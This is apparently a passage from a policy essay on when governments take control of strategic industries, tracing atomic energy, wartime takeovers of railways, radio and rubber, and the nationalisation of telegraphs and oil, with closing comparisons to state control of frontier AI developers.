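Private insurers would cover only about $60 million of accident liability per nuclear plant, much less than a disaster might cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor had to buy all the insurance available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. DuPont had asked for similar protection in 1942. In both cases the government took on a risk that private companies would not accept, but in 1957 it did not take ownership in return.

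Next, a 1964 law allowed companies to own nuclear fuel, which they had been leasing from the government, and from 1973 they were required to own it. The government kept the enrichment plants, which raise the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium, and from 1969 it sold enrichment as a service. It sold the enrichment business to private investors in 1998.

State control of nuclear power continued under private ownership, since nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without federal permission. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, whose duty to promote the industry had undermined its work as a safety regulator, and gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 2024 ADVANCE Act aims to make reviews of new reactors more efficient and predictable. Congress has changed the licensing process many times but has never dropped the licence requirement.

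### The secrecy rule in court

The rule that atomic information is secret from the start survived the 1954 Act. Its main test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article contained restricted data regardless of where he had found the information.

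A federal judge blocked publication while the case went on. The magazine appealed, but in September, before the appeal court had ruled, a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's own conclusions secret, so the rule is still law but may not survive a serious free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

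### Britain and France

Britain and France also developed their bombs in state organisations. Unlike the United States, they began nuclear power with state-owned stations, mainly because both had nationalised electricity in the 1940s. A power station of any kind would normally have belonged to the state.

Britain later sold its more modern reactors to private investors, in 1996. France sold a minority of shares in its national electricity company, EDF, in 2005 and had bought them all back by 2023. Power reactors probably had much the same strategic importance in all three countries, and who owned them depended more on how each country organised its electricity supply.

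### What kept weapons in and let power out

Different parts of the American monopoly ended at different times, and some have not ended at all.

| | Under the 1946 Act | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Government monopoly | No change of ownership |
| Enrichment | Government plants | Government business until 1998 |
| Reactor fuel | Government property | Private ownership allowed from 1964 |
| Power reactors | Private ownership banned in practice | Private ownership under licence from 1954 |
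| Information | Secret unless released | Wider access from 1954, but the rule remains |

The government took over atomic energy quickly because of the war. Spending on it was tiny until the United States began preparing to fight, and the Army joined the project within months of Pearl Harbor. But Congress created the legal monopoly a year after Japan surrendered, and kept it while most of the wartime economy returned to private business. The war left the government owning the plants, which made a monopoly the easy choice, but it doesn't explain why Congress also banned competitors.

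Cost does not explain the ban either. No private investor would have paid $2.2 billion for an untested weapon with one possible customer, so the government had to pay. But if cost had been the only obstacle, companies would have stayed away without a law. Power reactors were also too expensive for most companies in the 1950s, yet the government gave up ownership and offered subsidies.

Military use explains the monopoly better, but not fully, because private companies design and build warplanes and missiles in their own factories. A single atomic bomb could do far more damage in the wrong hands. The risk of a hold-up, which Hart and colleagues describe, was another reason to keep the bombs out of private hands. At first, Congress did not trust even the armed forces with them. According to the commentary *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces gained custody of nearly all the weapons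 from the Eisenhower administration onwards, but still needed the President's authority to use them.

Strict control was practical because the material for a bomb was scarce. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large, conspicuous plants could make, so inspectors could count it and soldiers could guard it. In the 1946 Act, the U.S. Congress therefore exempted research facilities too small to supply a bomb and let the Commission distribute material to researchers only in amounts too small for a weapon.

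Control of nuclear material has lasted much better than control of the knowledge. In 1944, as Gosling recounts, Bush and his colleague James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Thirty years later, Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb without a security clearance.

The best explanation is therefore a combination of extreme military danger and a material that the state could guard. This explanation also fits the order in which the monopoly loosened. Congress kept the weapons, licensed the reactors, and held on to enrichment for decades before giving it up. An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or, if it runs the uranium through more stages, the core of a bomb. If importance alone had determined control, Congress would have had little reason to treat weapons and power stations so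 differently, since both came from the same science and partly from the same laboratories.

Governments may find it harder to divide AI in this way. Ordinary power-station fuel cannot explode like a bomb unless it is enriched further, but a model that finds security flaws for a company to fix can also find them for an attacker. A finished model is also a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. The specialised chips used to train it are more like uranium, because they are scarce physical goods and few factories can make the best ones.

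## Does control taken in wartime last?

The US government's monopoly on atomic energy outlasted the war that produced it, but most wartime control of technology has not lasted as long. In the two world wars, governments ran railways, telephones, radio stations and rubber plants, then handed nearly all of them to private owners. In some of these industries, they kept more regulatory power than they had before.

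### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew. In his account, government grows slowly in normal times, expands suddenly in a crisis and stays large while the emergency lasts. It then shrinks, and slow growth resumes. A crisis produces a ratchet only if government remains larger afterwards than it would have been without the crisis.

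Suppose an index of government power (with invented numbers) stands at 100 and normally rises by 2 a year, so that it would reach 112 after six years. If a war pushes it to 180 but it falls back to 112 by the sixth year, the war has had no lasting effect, even though government is more powerful than it was at the start. There is a ratchet if the index falls only to 125 and then stays above its old path.

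Higgs cares more about the government's authority over economic decisions than about its budget. A government that buys more rifles in a war is doing more of what it already did, but when it conscripts soldiers or decides which factories get aluminium, it takes over decisions that other people used to make. He argues that officials expand their authority partly to hide the cost of a war. If they taxed people and paid market prices for everything, voters would see the full cost and might stop supporting the policy.

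The retreat is incomplete partly because agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts. Higgs puts more weight on a change in beliefs, as people who have lived under emergency controls come to accept them. In his account, a crisis expands government only if prevailing beliefs allow it. According to the Independent Institute's summary of the book, President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief to the unemployed in the depression of the 1890s because it clashed with his view of the Constitution, and his side won. The condition is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can explain any crisis that produced no ratchet by saying that opinion was not ready for one.

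### Railways

In the winter of 1917, freight trains jammed the lines to a few ports on the American east coast. Rockoff (2004), in *Until It's Over, Over There*, blames extreme cold, unprecedented demand and an early priority system. Under this system, railways gave preference to any wagon said to carry war goods, and long lines of these wagons then waited to be unloaded.

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways, but not legal title to them, on 28 December 1917 under a clause in a 1916 army spending law. Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government suspended the antitrust laws, rented the railways from their owners for a standard payment and ran them as one system. A new agency, the Railroad Administration, directed about 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

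This arrangement had a time limit almost from the start. In 1918 Congress guaranteed the railways' return within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center. Congress debated the terms throughout 1919, and the companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, the Railroad Administration then spent years settling accounts and did not formally close until 1939.

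The Transportation Act (U.S. Congress, 1920) ended federal operation of the railways and amended the 1887 law under which the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated them. The Commission could now set minimum rates, oversee the companies' finances and regulate their mergers. The Act also set up a board to mediate labour disputes. The owners had recovered their railways but had less freedom to run them than before the war.

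This looks like a ratchet, although the war was probably not the only cause. By 1917 the federal government had already regulated railways for thirty years, and reformers had been calling for many of the 1920 measures for years. Congress might have adopted some of them without the war, but ending federal control forced it to write a major railway law at once.

Martorelli (2024) calls the 26 months of federal control reasonably successful but controversial, and points out that the government did not repeat the takeover in the next world war. It relied mainly on priorities and extended regulation instead.

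### Telephones and telegraphs

Congress authorised the takeover of the telephone and telegraph networks in July 1918. The Post Office took control on 31 July and held it for a year. The companies again kept legal title and received compensation.

The military case for taking over the telephones was much weaker than for the railways. Trains depended on the telegraph, but the blog Purple Motes (2010) finds that neither this nor any other specific wartime need clearly justified taking every telephone system. The Postmaster General promised to improve service to the public, which was a peacetime aim. The war gave American supporters of public telephone ownership an opportunity. Support for it had been growing for years, according to a book review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), and almost every other country already had it.

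Some of them hoped to keep the networks. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a memorandum in Wilson's papers from the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library, valued the property of the Bell System, the dominant telephone group, at about $1.2 billion and all the other telephone companies at no more than $400 million. It gave the expense of buying the companies during a costly war as the main public objection to permanent ownership, but considered this objection temporary.

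In *The Wires Go to War*, Janson and Yoo (2013) ask why the government gave up control of the telephones. They conclude that a war can justify extraordinary powers only up to a point, and they think governments have difficulty overseeing industries in which technology changes quickly and companies need a lot of capital. If they are right, high capital costs were one reason the telephones returned to private owners, contrary to the claim that state control grows as costs rise.

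Many people considered the takeover a failure, which also damaged the reputation of public ownership. A year of government control seems to have made people less tolerant of it, whereas Higgs expects such experience to make them more tolerant.

AT&T, which owned the Bell System, remained a private monopoly, and government bodies supervised its prices and service quality. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that after the takeover, local competition became more tightly regulated and in some places illegal. This is consistent with a weaker ratchet, but state commissions were already regulating telephone companies before the war, so it is hard to say how much the takeover added.

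### Why the Navy lost radio

The military case for controlling radio was far stronger, because warships out of sight of land had no other quick way to communicate with headquarters. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took over the commercial stations under a 1912 law that allowed the President to do this in wartime, with compensation.

A few weeks after the armistice of November 1918, House Democrats introduced a bill to give the Navy permanent control of radio. TWICE reports that Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels defended the plan as a matter of national security during four days of hearings that December. President Wilson also supported it, but Reason reports that it was soon clear Congress would not pass the bill.

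The Navy had lost its best political chance in early November, just before the war ended, when Republicans, who were less friendly to state control, won both houses of Congress. A history of Navy radio on EarlyRadioHistory.us concludes that Wilson must have realised after this defeat that Daniels would fail. The armistice then ended the emergency. The 1912 law already let the President take over stations in another war, so the Navy had to explain why it needed to run them in peacetime as well.

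Radio companies had also opposed a milder bill, which would have let the Navy carry commercial messages and buy coastal stations from owners who wanted to sell. Edward Nally, who managed the American branch of the British company Marconi, objected that the government could undercut its competitors because its own rates would not be regulated. According to EarlyRadioHistory.us, he thought the offer to buy stations showed that the government wanted to drive out commercial operators, and he complained that the bill did not specify who would decide a fair price.

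Finally, the government had a cheaper way to deal with its main security worry, foreign control of long-distance radio. American Marconi was about to get its stations back, and its British parent was negotiating to buy key radio technology from General Electric. On 7 April 1919, Rear Admiral William Bullard met General Electric's directors in New York. A participant recalled in Radio Broadcast that Bullard impressed on them how serious the matter was for the country.

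General Electric broke off the sale. It founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October, and RCA soon bought American Marconi. Macmillan's *Regulating a New Medium* describes RCA as a compromise, a government-approved private monopoly that General Electric developed because some members of Congress and business leaders opposed a public monopoly. The commercial stations returned to private operation in 1920. Stations needed a federal licence, but that rule predated the war.

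The Navy therefore lost its monopoly but kept the country's main long-distance stations out of foreign hands. This result fits well with Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic, under which a country worries about supplies that an enemy could cut off. A reliable domestic owner, public or private, removes much of that danger. The fear may also have been excessive. Reason cites the historian Hugh Aitken's view that people exaggerated the threat of a Marconi monopoly.

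### Synthetic rubber

Private companies owned the railways, telephones and most radio stations before the war, so the government had owners to return them to. The synthetic rubber industry had no previous owners because the government had built it.

In 1939, rubber was the most important and most vulnerable of America's strategic imports. Officials had started a small stockpile but, according to *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1958), had apparently given no thought to making enough of a substitute at home. Early in 1942, Japan conquered the parts of Asia that grew most of the world's natural rubber. The US government paid for a set of synthetic rubber plants and hired private companies to run them, the same arrangement it used for atomic energy.

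The plants remained government property for a decade after the war. In the Rubber Act of 1948, the U.S. Congress declared that a free and competitive private industry would serve national security best, but the Act barred the sale of the plants for the time being. According to a message from President Truman (The American Presidency Project, 1950), the Act allowed the government to keep producing rubber, maintain idle plants and require manufacturers to use synthetic rubber in certain products.

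The Korean War then delayed a sale of the rubber plants. In a January 1952 message, Truman warned against anything that might interrupt production (Truman Library, 1952). The country was again in open conflict, its rubber stockpile was below target, and it was already using all the available plants.

In 1953 President Eisenhower approved a plan to sell the government's synthetic rubber plants. TIME reported that there were 28, that they supplied nearly all of the nation's synthetic rubber, and that the asking price was about $350 million, some $200 million less than they had cost. Congress set up a commission to handle the sales and required it to consult the Attorney General on how to encourage competition. Private companies took over most of the plants in 1955. Under U.S. Congress' *Public Law 336* (1955), one unsold plant would stay on standby if no buyer came forward.

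The government gave up ownership, but the contracts also contained a national-security clause as a safeguard for emergencies. The American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 10678* shows that officials continued to administer the clause after the sales.

The strategic importance of rubber therefore affected when the government sold the plants more than whether it sold them. Atomic energy also began in government plants, so who built the industries does not explain why the state kept one and sold the other. The danger of the product probably explains it, since rubber was essential to an army but a private rubber factory threatened no one.

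### Power Jets

Britain nationalised Power Jets, the small company that had been developing Frank Whittle's jet engine since 1936. By early 1944 nearly every British engine company was designing its own jets, and Grace's Guide reports that Power Jets could no longer earn a realistic income. Its shareholders accepted £135,563 for its assets that spring.

Whittle himself had asked for a much larger takeover. In April 1943 he proposed to Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, that the state nationalise the whole jet-engine industry. According to the timeline *Power Jets a brief resumé*, he argued that only Power Jets' shareholders had risked private money, while other companies had received Power Jets' patents and know-how along with government contracts.

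Cripps bought only Power Jets. He told Parliament that the national interest required a permanent government-owned research centre for this kind of engine (Hansard, 1944). When an MP asked whether private companies could still develop the jet, Cripps replied that several were already doing so under government contract, mostly with facilities the government had supplied. He added that the centre would share its results with them.

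In 1946 the government turned the company into the National Gas Turbine Establishment and left manufacturing to private industry. The responsible minister, John Wilmot, argued that large private manufacturers were a military asset because they could expand quickly in an emergency (Hansard, 1946).

State ownership lasted in this case, but the state had taken over only research, and the engine manufacturers stayed in private hands. Jets became much more important after 1944, yet Britain did not nationalise Rolls-Royce, the main manufacturer, until the company went bankrupt in 1971.

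### What went back and what stayed

| Case | Legal form | What the state ran | How control ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917–1920 | Temporary operation, with rent for the owners | The railways, as one system | Congress returned them on 1 March 1920 | Wider regulation of rates, finances and mergers |
| US telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919 | Temporary operation, with compensation | Both networks, through the Post Office | The companies got them back after a year | A private monopoly with regulated rates and service |
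| US radio, 1917–1920 | Temporary operation under a wartime order | Commercial stations, through the Navy | Congress refused a permanent monopoly | The pre-war licence rule and an American-owned RCA |
| US synthetic rubber, 1942–1955 | Full ownership, with private contractors | Plants that made nearly all of the country's synthetic rubber | The government sold the plants | A security clause in the sale contracts |
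| Power Jets, from 1944 | Full ownership by purchase | Jet-engine research and development | It became a state laboratory in 1946 | Public research, with manufacture mainly private until 1971 |

In all four American cases, private companies ended up owning and running the industry. The evidence that regulation lasted is less consistent. Regulation clearly grew for railways and probably for telephones, but both industries had regulators before the war. The government kept only a contract clause over rubber, and the licence rule for radio did not come from the war.

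These cases support a weaker version of the ratchet effect, in which the state usually gives the industry back but sometimes keeps more authority over it than it had before. The railways, telephones and radio all returned to private hands after the same war and the same change of power in Congress, so the five cases are not independent tests. All five began with a government taking control, so they cannot show how often a war leads to a takeover.

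A broader study, *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015), avoids some of these problems. It examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This matches the railway case well, but the study measured regulation across whole economies, so it cannot show what happened to strategic technologies.

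State control of radio and railways fell sharply once the wartime emergency was over, although radio was as useful to a navy in 1920 as it had been in 1918 and trains still carried the country's freight. This timing counts against the claim that importance drives state control.

### Higgs and his critics

Many economists doubt there is much of a ratchet even for government as a whole. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) found apparent ratchets in US federal spending since 1800 at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and the way each year's figure depends on the last, he could clearly identify only those of the First World War and the Depression.

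The economist Tyler Cowen argued that most of the growth in government would have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, but still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib (2014) that Sweden had not escaped the crisis, because its government's share of national output rose by 25 percentage points in the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen replied that Swedish spending had then returned to its long-run trend, which contradicts Higgs. Caplan thought the trend itself had changed in the 1930s.

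His fuller answer is in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*. He points out that his theory was never only about spending, and that the most important legacies of a crisis are institutions and beliefs. He gives the example of the Americans who worked for the government in the Second World War and returned to their law firms and universities with new contacts and a taste for power. They influenced foreign and defence policy for decades, an effect that budget figures would not show.

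The railways support Higgs on this point, because a measure of spending would miss the Interstate Commerce Commission's new powers. But beliefs are harder to measure than spending, and after any war it is easy to find a few people who changed their minds.

Rockoff's history of the First World War offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It finds that the war left few lasting institutions. The War Industries Board, which set priorities for industrial materials, closed so abruptly that its chairman paid some employees' fares home. Yet almost every New Deal programme of the 1930s followed a wartime precedent, and many of the officials who ran them had learned the work during the war. Rockoff thinks President Franklin Roosevelt would have expanded federal power anyway, but probably more slowly. Wartime controls can therefore make it easier to expand state power later, even after the government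 has given them up.

Governments may also find it harder to give up control during a long rivalry than after a war. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) summarises a study of relations between the United States and China since the 1970s, in which each government's expansion acts as a crisis for the other. Because this pressure keeps recurring, neither government has much chance to cut back. In 1918 Congress could promise to return the railways after a peace treaty, but competition over AI has no comparable end date. If that competition leads governments to take control of AI developers, they may keep control for longer than they did with the railways or telephones.

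## When do governments nationalise industries in peacetime?

War explains many government takeovers, but governments also nationalise in peacetime. Britain bought its telegraph companies in 1870 to make telegrams cheaper and more widely available. In May 1914, shortly before the First World War, it agreed to buy a majority stake in an oil company to secure fuel for its navy. Researchers have since compared dozens of countries and found that governments tend to nationalise when an industry is valuable and they face few obstacles. These studies provide much less evidence about the role of strategic importance, because almost none of them measured it.

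### Britain buys the telegraphs

Private companies ran Britain's inland telegraphs, and by the 1860s chambers of commerce were complaining that telegrams cost too much, contained mistakes and did not reach enough of the country. Most newspapers resented the companies' monopoly of the news. Supporters of a state service pointed to Belgium and Switzerland, which already had one.

The Telegraph Act of 1868 let the Postmaster General buy the telegraph companies and required a uniform charge for telegrams throughout the country (UK Parliament, *Telegraph Act 1869*). The companies had turned down an early offer to repay their capital and compensate them for future growth and the forced sale. According to Hansard, they became "much more amenable to reason" once the bill had passed its second reading. They settled for twenty times their annual net profits, based on figures up to June 1868 (Hansard,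 July 1869). Because the price depended on profits, it arguably rewarded the companies for the high charges that had made them unpopular.

The government first expected to pay about £3–4 million for the telegraph system, and then about £6 million. An article quoted in Scientific American's *The Proposed Postal Telegraph* put the price at £6.5 million and correctly predicted annual losses for some years. The final price was much higher. According to Grace's Guide's *Postal Telegraphs*, the state created £10,948,173 of stock to compensate the owners. That was about twenty times the annual revenue of the system the Post Office took over in January 1870.

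Railway rights accounted for part of the overrun. Many telegraph lines ran beside railway tracks, and History of Information's *The Electric Telegraph Company is Nationalized* explains that the original estimates left out the cost of buying the railway companies' rights over these routes. A later estimate allowed about £700,000 for these rights, but the state eventually paid at least £2 million. Frank Scudamore, the Post Office official in charge of the plans, had at first expected to complete the network for £200,000, but it cost about £1.7 million.

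Scudamore had also predicted that running costs would take 51–56% of the telegraphs' earnings, but they took more than 92.5% on average. In 1900–01 the service lost £237,641, and interest on the purchase stock added £294,860, so it would have lost money that year even if the companies had cost nothing. History of Information attributes the losses to the Post Office keeping prices low so that more people could afford to send telegrams. Cheap telegrams were one of the main aims of the purchase, so the losses show that taxpayers paid for part of the benefit, not that the purchase failed.

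Strategic importance had little to do with Britain's nationalisation of the telegraphs. The state bought the domestic network, but the 1868 Act exempted the two companies that ran cables to America, and international submarine cables stayed in private hands. These cables probably mattered more to Britain's diplomacy and defence than domestic telegrams did.

### A majority stake in Anglo-Persian

The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, founded in London in 1909, held the rights to an oilfield in Persia, now Iran. The Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil. Century Ireland's *British government buys Anglo-Persian Oil Company* (1914) reports that the navy needed a reserve large enough for a war. Winston Churchill was then the minister in charge of the navy.

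In an agreement of 20 May 1914, the British government promised the Anglo-Persian Oil Company £2.2 million. The Spectator (1914) listed £2,000,000 in ordinary shares, £1,000 in preference shares and £199,000 in debentures, which are loans to a company. Iran Chamber Society's *History of Iran* puts the government's stake at 51%, but Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* puts it at 53%. The government did not have to force anyone to sell, because it was putting new capital into the company. A newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Oil for British Navy*, said the company needed the money for pipelines, refineries and tankers to fulfil a large supply contract with the navy.

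The company and the Admiralty signed that contract on the same day. The government kept the price of the oil secret, so the public could not judge whether the navy had got a good deal. The government also gained the right to appoint two directors with a veto. This covered any board decision according to The Spectator and Encyclopaedia Iranica, but only questions of British national interest according to Iran Chamber Society.

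The two directors seem to have used the veto rarely, if ever. In October 1918 an MP complained that the government had made no statement on the company's progress since 1914. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Andrew Bonar Law, replied that the directors represented the government's interests, and referred him to the company's annual reports and its chairman's speeches to shareholders (Hansard (1918)). Four years after approving the purchase of a majority stake, Parliament was getting the same information as a private investor.

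The British government's purchase of shares in Anglo-Persian is the best peacetime evidence that strategic importance leads to state control. The navy needed oil before the government bought any shares, which fits Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic well. But the company had also sought out the government. Henry (2021), in *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion*, argues that earlier historians paid too little attention to dealings between the two, and asks how the chairman, Charles Greenway, won over the Foreign Office and the Admiralty. *The British Government and the Oil Companies 1912–1924* (2009) similarly argues that histories of state intervention hardly ever mention that private industry helped to lead the move away from laissez-faire before 1914. Anglo-Persian got capital and a large customer, and its managers kept running the business.

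### How a company loses its bargaining power

In 1951 Iran nationalised the oilfields of Anglo-Persian, by then renamed Anglo-Iranian, which were the company's main business. The British state's majority stake did not prevent this.

The American economist Raymond Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain explains why oil companies are so exposed to nationalisation. A company that has not yet invested can go elsewhere, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has built wells and pipelines, it cannot take them away, so the government can demand a larger share.

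Suppose a field would bring in $2 billion a year and cost $0.5 billion a year to run, leaving $1.5 billion. If the company needs $1 billion a year to justify drilling, the government can ask for at most $0.5 billion a year. Once the company has drilled, it is better off pumping than leaving as long as it covers its running costs, so the government can raise its share to almost $1.5 billion.

This is the hold-up problem that Hart and colleagues describe, but with the government exploiting the company. According to FREE Policy Briefs (2022), the problem is particularly severe in oil because the sunk investments are enormous.

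The obsolescing bargain explains why a government can take more, but it could do so through taxes and leave the more efficient private company in charge. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin take up this puzzle in a summary of their research on VoxEU. A tax that rose with the oil price would give the government its windfall and still leave companies a reason to invest. But the government is both a party to the tax agreement and the only body that can enforce it. It will keep its word only if it expects to gain more from efficient production in future than from seizing the company now. In simplified form, it seizes the company when

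G(p) > L

where G(p) is the immediate gain from seizure at the current oil price *p*, and L is the value of the future revenue that seizure would destroy. When the price is unusually high, G rises more than L, because the price will probably fall back. Checks on the government also matter, since a parliament or court may stop a leader from taking the quick gain.

### Railways before 1914

The largest study of railway nationalisation comes closest to testing the role of strategic importance. Bogart (2009), in *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems*, compared countries that nationalised their railways between 1860 and 1912 with those that did not. Geddes recommends this kind of comparison, which collections of famous takeovers lack. Bogart's 2008 draft covers 35 countries or colonies and more than 1,200 combinations of country and year.

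No source listed how many miles each state had nationalised, so Bogart estimated it from any fall in the number of miles that private companies owned. This method counts some closed lines as nationalised and misses some nationalisations in years when companies were also building track. By this estimate, eighteen countries or colonies had nationalised a significant share of their network, while others, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Spain, had nationalised little or nothing.

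Military threat strongly predicted nationalisation. Bogart measured it with an index of neighbouring countries' military capability. In a comparison of 29 countries in 1910, an increase of about one standard deviation in this index raised the probability of nationalisation by about 67 percentage points. That figure is very uncertain, because the standard error of the underlying estimate was about half the size of the estimate. A second analysis followed the same countries over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them. In that analysis, a one-unit rise in the logarithmic index was associated with an increase of 3 to 8 percentage points in the nationalised share of the network. Being at war made no clear difference.

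Legal and political institutions also mattered. In the 1910 comparison, countries with French or German civil law were about 65 percentage points more likely to have nationalised railways than those with common law or Scandinavian law. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of constraints on the executive lowered the probability by 27 percentage points. In Switzerland, such constraints delayed nationalisation. Voters rejected the purchase of one railway in 1891, and the government won a referendum on buying five only after a long campaign. It then offered an average of 406 francs a share, below the market price of 445 just before the law.

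Some governments nationalised railways for the revenue. Prussia's state railways supplied nearly 20% of the state's revenue, and Japanese ministers cited Prussian profits when they argued for nationalisation. Other governments took over lines that were going bankrupt. Bogart found that higher incomes were associated with more nationalisation in countries with dense networks and less in those with sparse ones. This fits the obsolescing bargain, since a dense network in a rich country is profitable and cannot be moved.

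The index of neighbours' strength measures an army's need for railways only indirectly. It combines military spending and personnel with energy use, iron and steel production and population, so it may partly reflect living next to industrial countries. France also nationalised railways in its west, even though Prussia lay to the east. Still, several histories of Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Japan agree that armies wanted state railways, so the statistical result is probably not a coincidence.

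### Oil after 1945

In oil, price predicts nationalisation better than any defence-related factor. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied takeovers worldwide from 1960 to 2006 in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*. The version they summarised on VoxEU ended in 2002 and included 73 takeovers. Governments were more likely to expropriate foreign-owned producers when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when political institutions were weak. The results held when they compared each country only with itself over time. Most takeovers happened in the 1970s. They almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and returned when prices recovered.

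In *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, Mahdavi (2014) instead dated nationalisation to the year a country set up a national oil company with majority state ownership. Mahdavi studied 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and used Bayesian logistic regression to estimate each country's chance of nationalising in each year.

| Change | Estimated chance of nationalising in a given year |
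|---|---|
| Oil price rises from average to three standard deviations above it | From about 1% to 4% |
| Country moves from full autocracy to full democracy | From 3% to below 1% |
| Country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel | From 1% to just under 5% |

The chance of nationalisation also rose when other countries had nationalised in the previous year, especially countries in the same region, and this effect faded after about two years. The American scholar Stephen Kobrin called this a domino effect. Building on his work, Mahdavi argues that the first country to nationalise risks an embargo or worse, but each country that escapes retaliation makes it less likely against the next.

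OPEC membership is a proxy for "resource nationalism", the feeling that foreigners are taking more than their share. It is a poor one, because the countries that joined already differed from the rest. Mahdavi's comparison of Iran and Saudi Arabia is more convincing. Iran received about 27% of the revenue from its oil in the 1940s, and the British side refused an even split. Saudi Arabia received about 62%, and in 1950 the American-owned company there agreed to split its profits equally. Iran nationalised in 1951, when oil prices were low, while Saudi Arabia waited until 1974 and took full ownership only in 1980. The comparison suggests that a company can postpone nationalisation by giving up some of its profits early enough, though two countries are too few to prove it.

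One weakness of the definition is that a government can create a national oil company without taking anything over. Uganda's, approved in 2012, is little more than a holding company. The model's estimate of the chance of nationalisation in the United States peaked at 10% in 1974, but the country never nationalised its oil industry. Mahdavi treats this as a weak prediction, though an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

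### Expropriation across industries

Looking beyond oil, Kobrin counted cases in which developing countries forced foreign investors to give up ownership, and other researchers later extended his records. All takeovers in the same industry, country and year counted as one act of expropriation, so seizing ten mines counted the same as seizing one. Expropriation was concentrated in a minority of countries. Between 1960 and 1985 there were 598 acts in 79 countries, and 28 governments were responsible for 374 of them.

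The link between political instability and expropriation may be weaker than many researchers suspected. David Jodice found that internal war was an important cause of expropriation in fifty developing countries between 1968 and 1976. When Minor tried to reproduce this finding from the published data in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, internal war explained at most 6.5% of the variation, and no more than 2% in most attempts. Jodice's strongest predictor, unstable export earnings, held up better in other work, including Kobrin's.

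High oil prices make seizure more tempting, but economic trouble also makes governments more likely to expropriate. These findings are consistent if governments short of money are the most tempted by a windfall, although none of these studies directly tested the effect of high prices and economic trouble together.

Natural resource industries are the most exposed to nationalisation. *Resource-based FDI and expropriation in developing economies* (Hajzler, 2014) found that governments expropriate foreign investments in resource extraction more than those in other sectors. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* reports that takeovers continued to decline after the 1970s, as governments sold state companies and promised to protect investors. Takeovers became somewhat more frequent from the mid-1990s, and Ostrowski cites recent work suggesting that a new wave of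 resource nationalism may have begun.

### What predicts nationalisation, and what the studies left out

| | Railways, 1860–1912 | Oil, after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the industry | More nationalisation where incomes were high and networks dense | More when the oil price was high |
| Weak checks on the government | More | More |
| Foreign ownership | A motive in several countries' histories | All the firms in one dataset were foreign-owned |
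| Other countries' example | Japan cited Prussia, but there was no statistical test | More after others had nationalised |
| Strategic importance | Measured only through neighbours' strength | Not measured |

Weak institutions are the most consistent predictor of nationalisation. Foreign ownership appears in nearly every account, but the studies can't show how much it matters, because the data used by Kobrin and by Guriev and colleagues include no domestically owned firms for comparison.

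Oil's market value seems to explain the timing of nationalisations better than security does. The oil studies measured market value, not military value. The two can rise together, as they did during the Arab oil embargo of 1973, so the price may partly reflect strategic importance. But armies and air forces needed oil as much in 1985 as in 1975, and nationalisations almost stopped when the price fell. One possible reason is that few private oil industries were left to take. Mahdavi's method allows for this by dropping each country once it has nationalised, and the price still matters.

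The studies are also a weak test of the claim that state control grows as costs rise. They show that governments take over expensive assets after private investors have paid for them. Only the bankrupt railways, and perhaps Anglo-Persian, come close to being cases where private money ran short.

### Wells, track and software

Reviewers in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on a later book by Mahdavi doubted that the oil results apply even to other minerals, and asked for more care in defining where the theory should hold. War on the Rocks suggests that the theory may apply to industries with high capital costs and easily extracted profits, in which case lithium should be like oil. Frontier AI has high capital costs, but its profits are not easy to extract.

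An AI company's data centres are expensive and hard to move, so a government can threaten to seize them much as it could an oilfield. Chips go out of date within years, though, while a good oilfield can produce for decades. A trained model is also a sunk investment, and a government that seized the file could run it without the company's consent. But the file would lose much of its value as rivals released better models, and the government would then need engineers to build the next one. Those engineers could resign, much as DuPont stopped running the government's plutonium plants after the war.

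A government's bargaining power over an AI developer may therefore rise each time the company finishes a data centre or a model, then fall again when the government wants the next generation. The government then has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, unless it cares mainly about the present model or wants to stop the next one.

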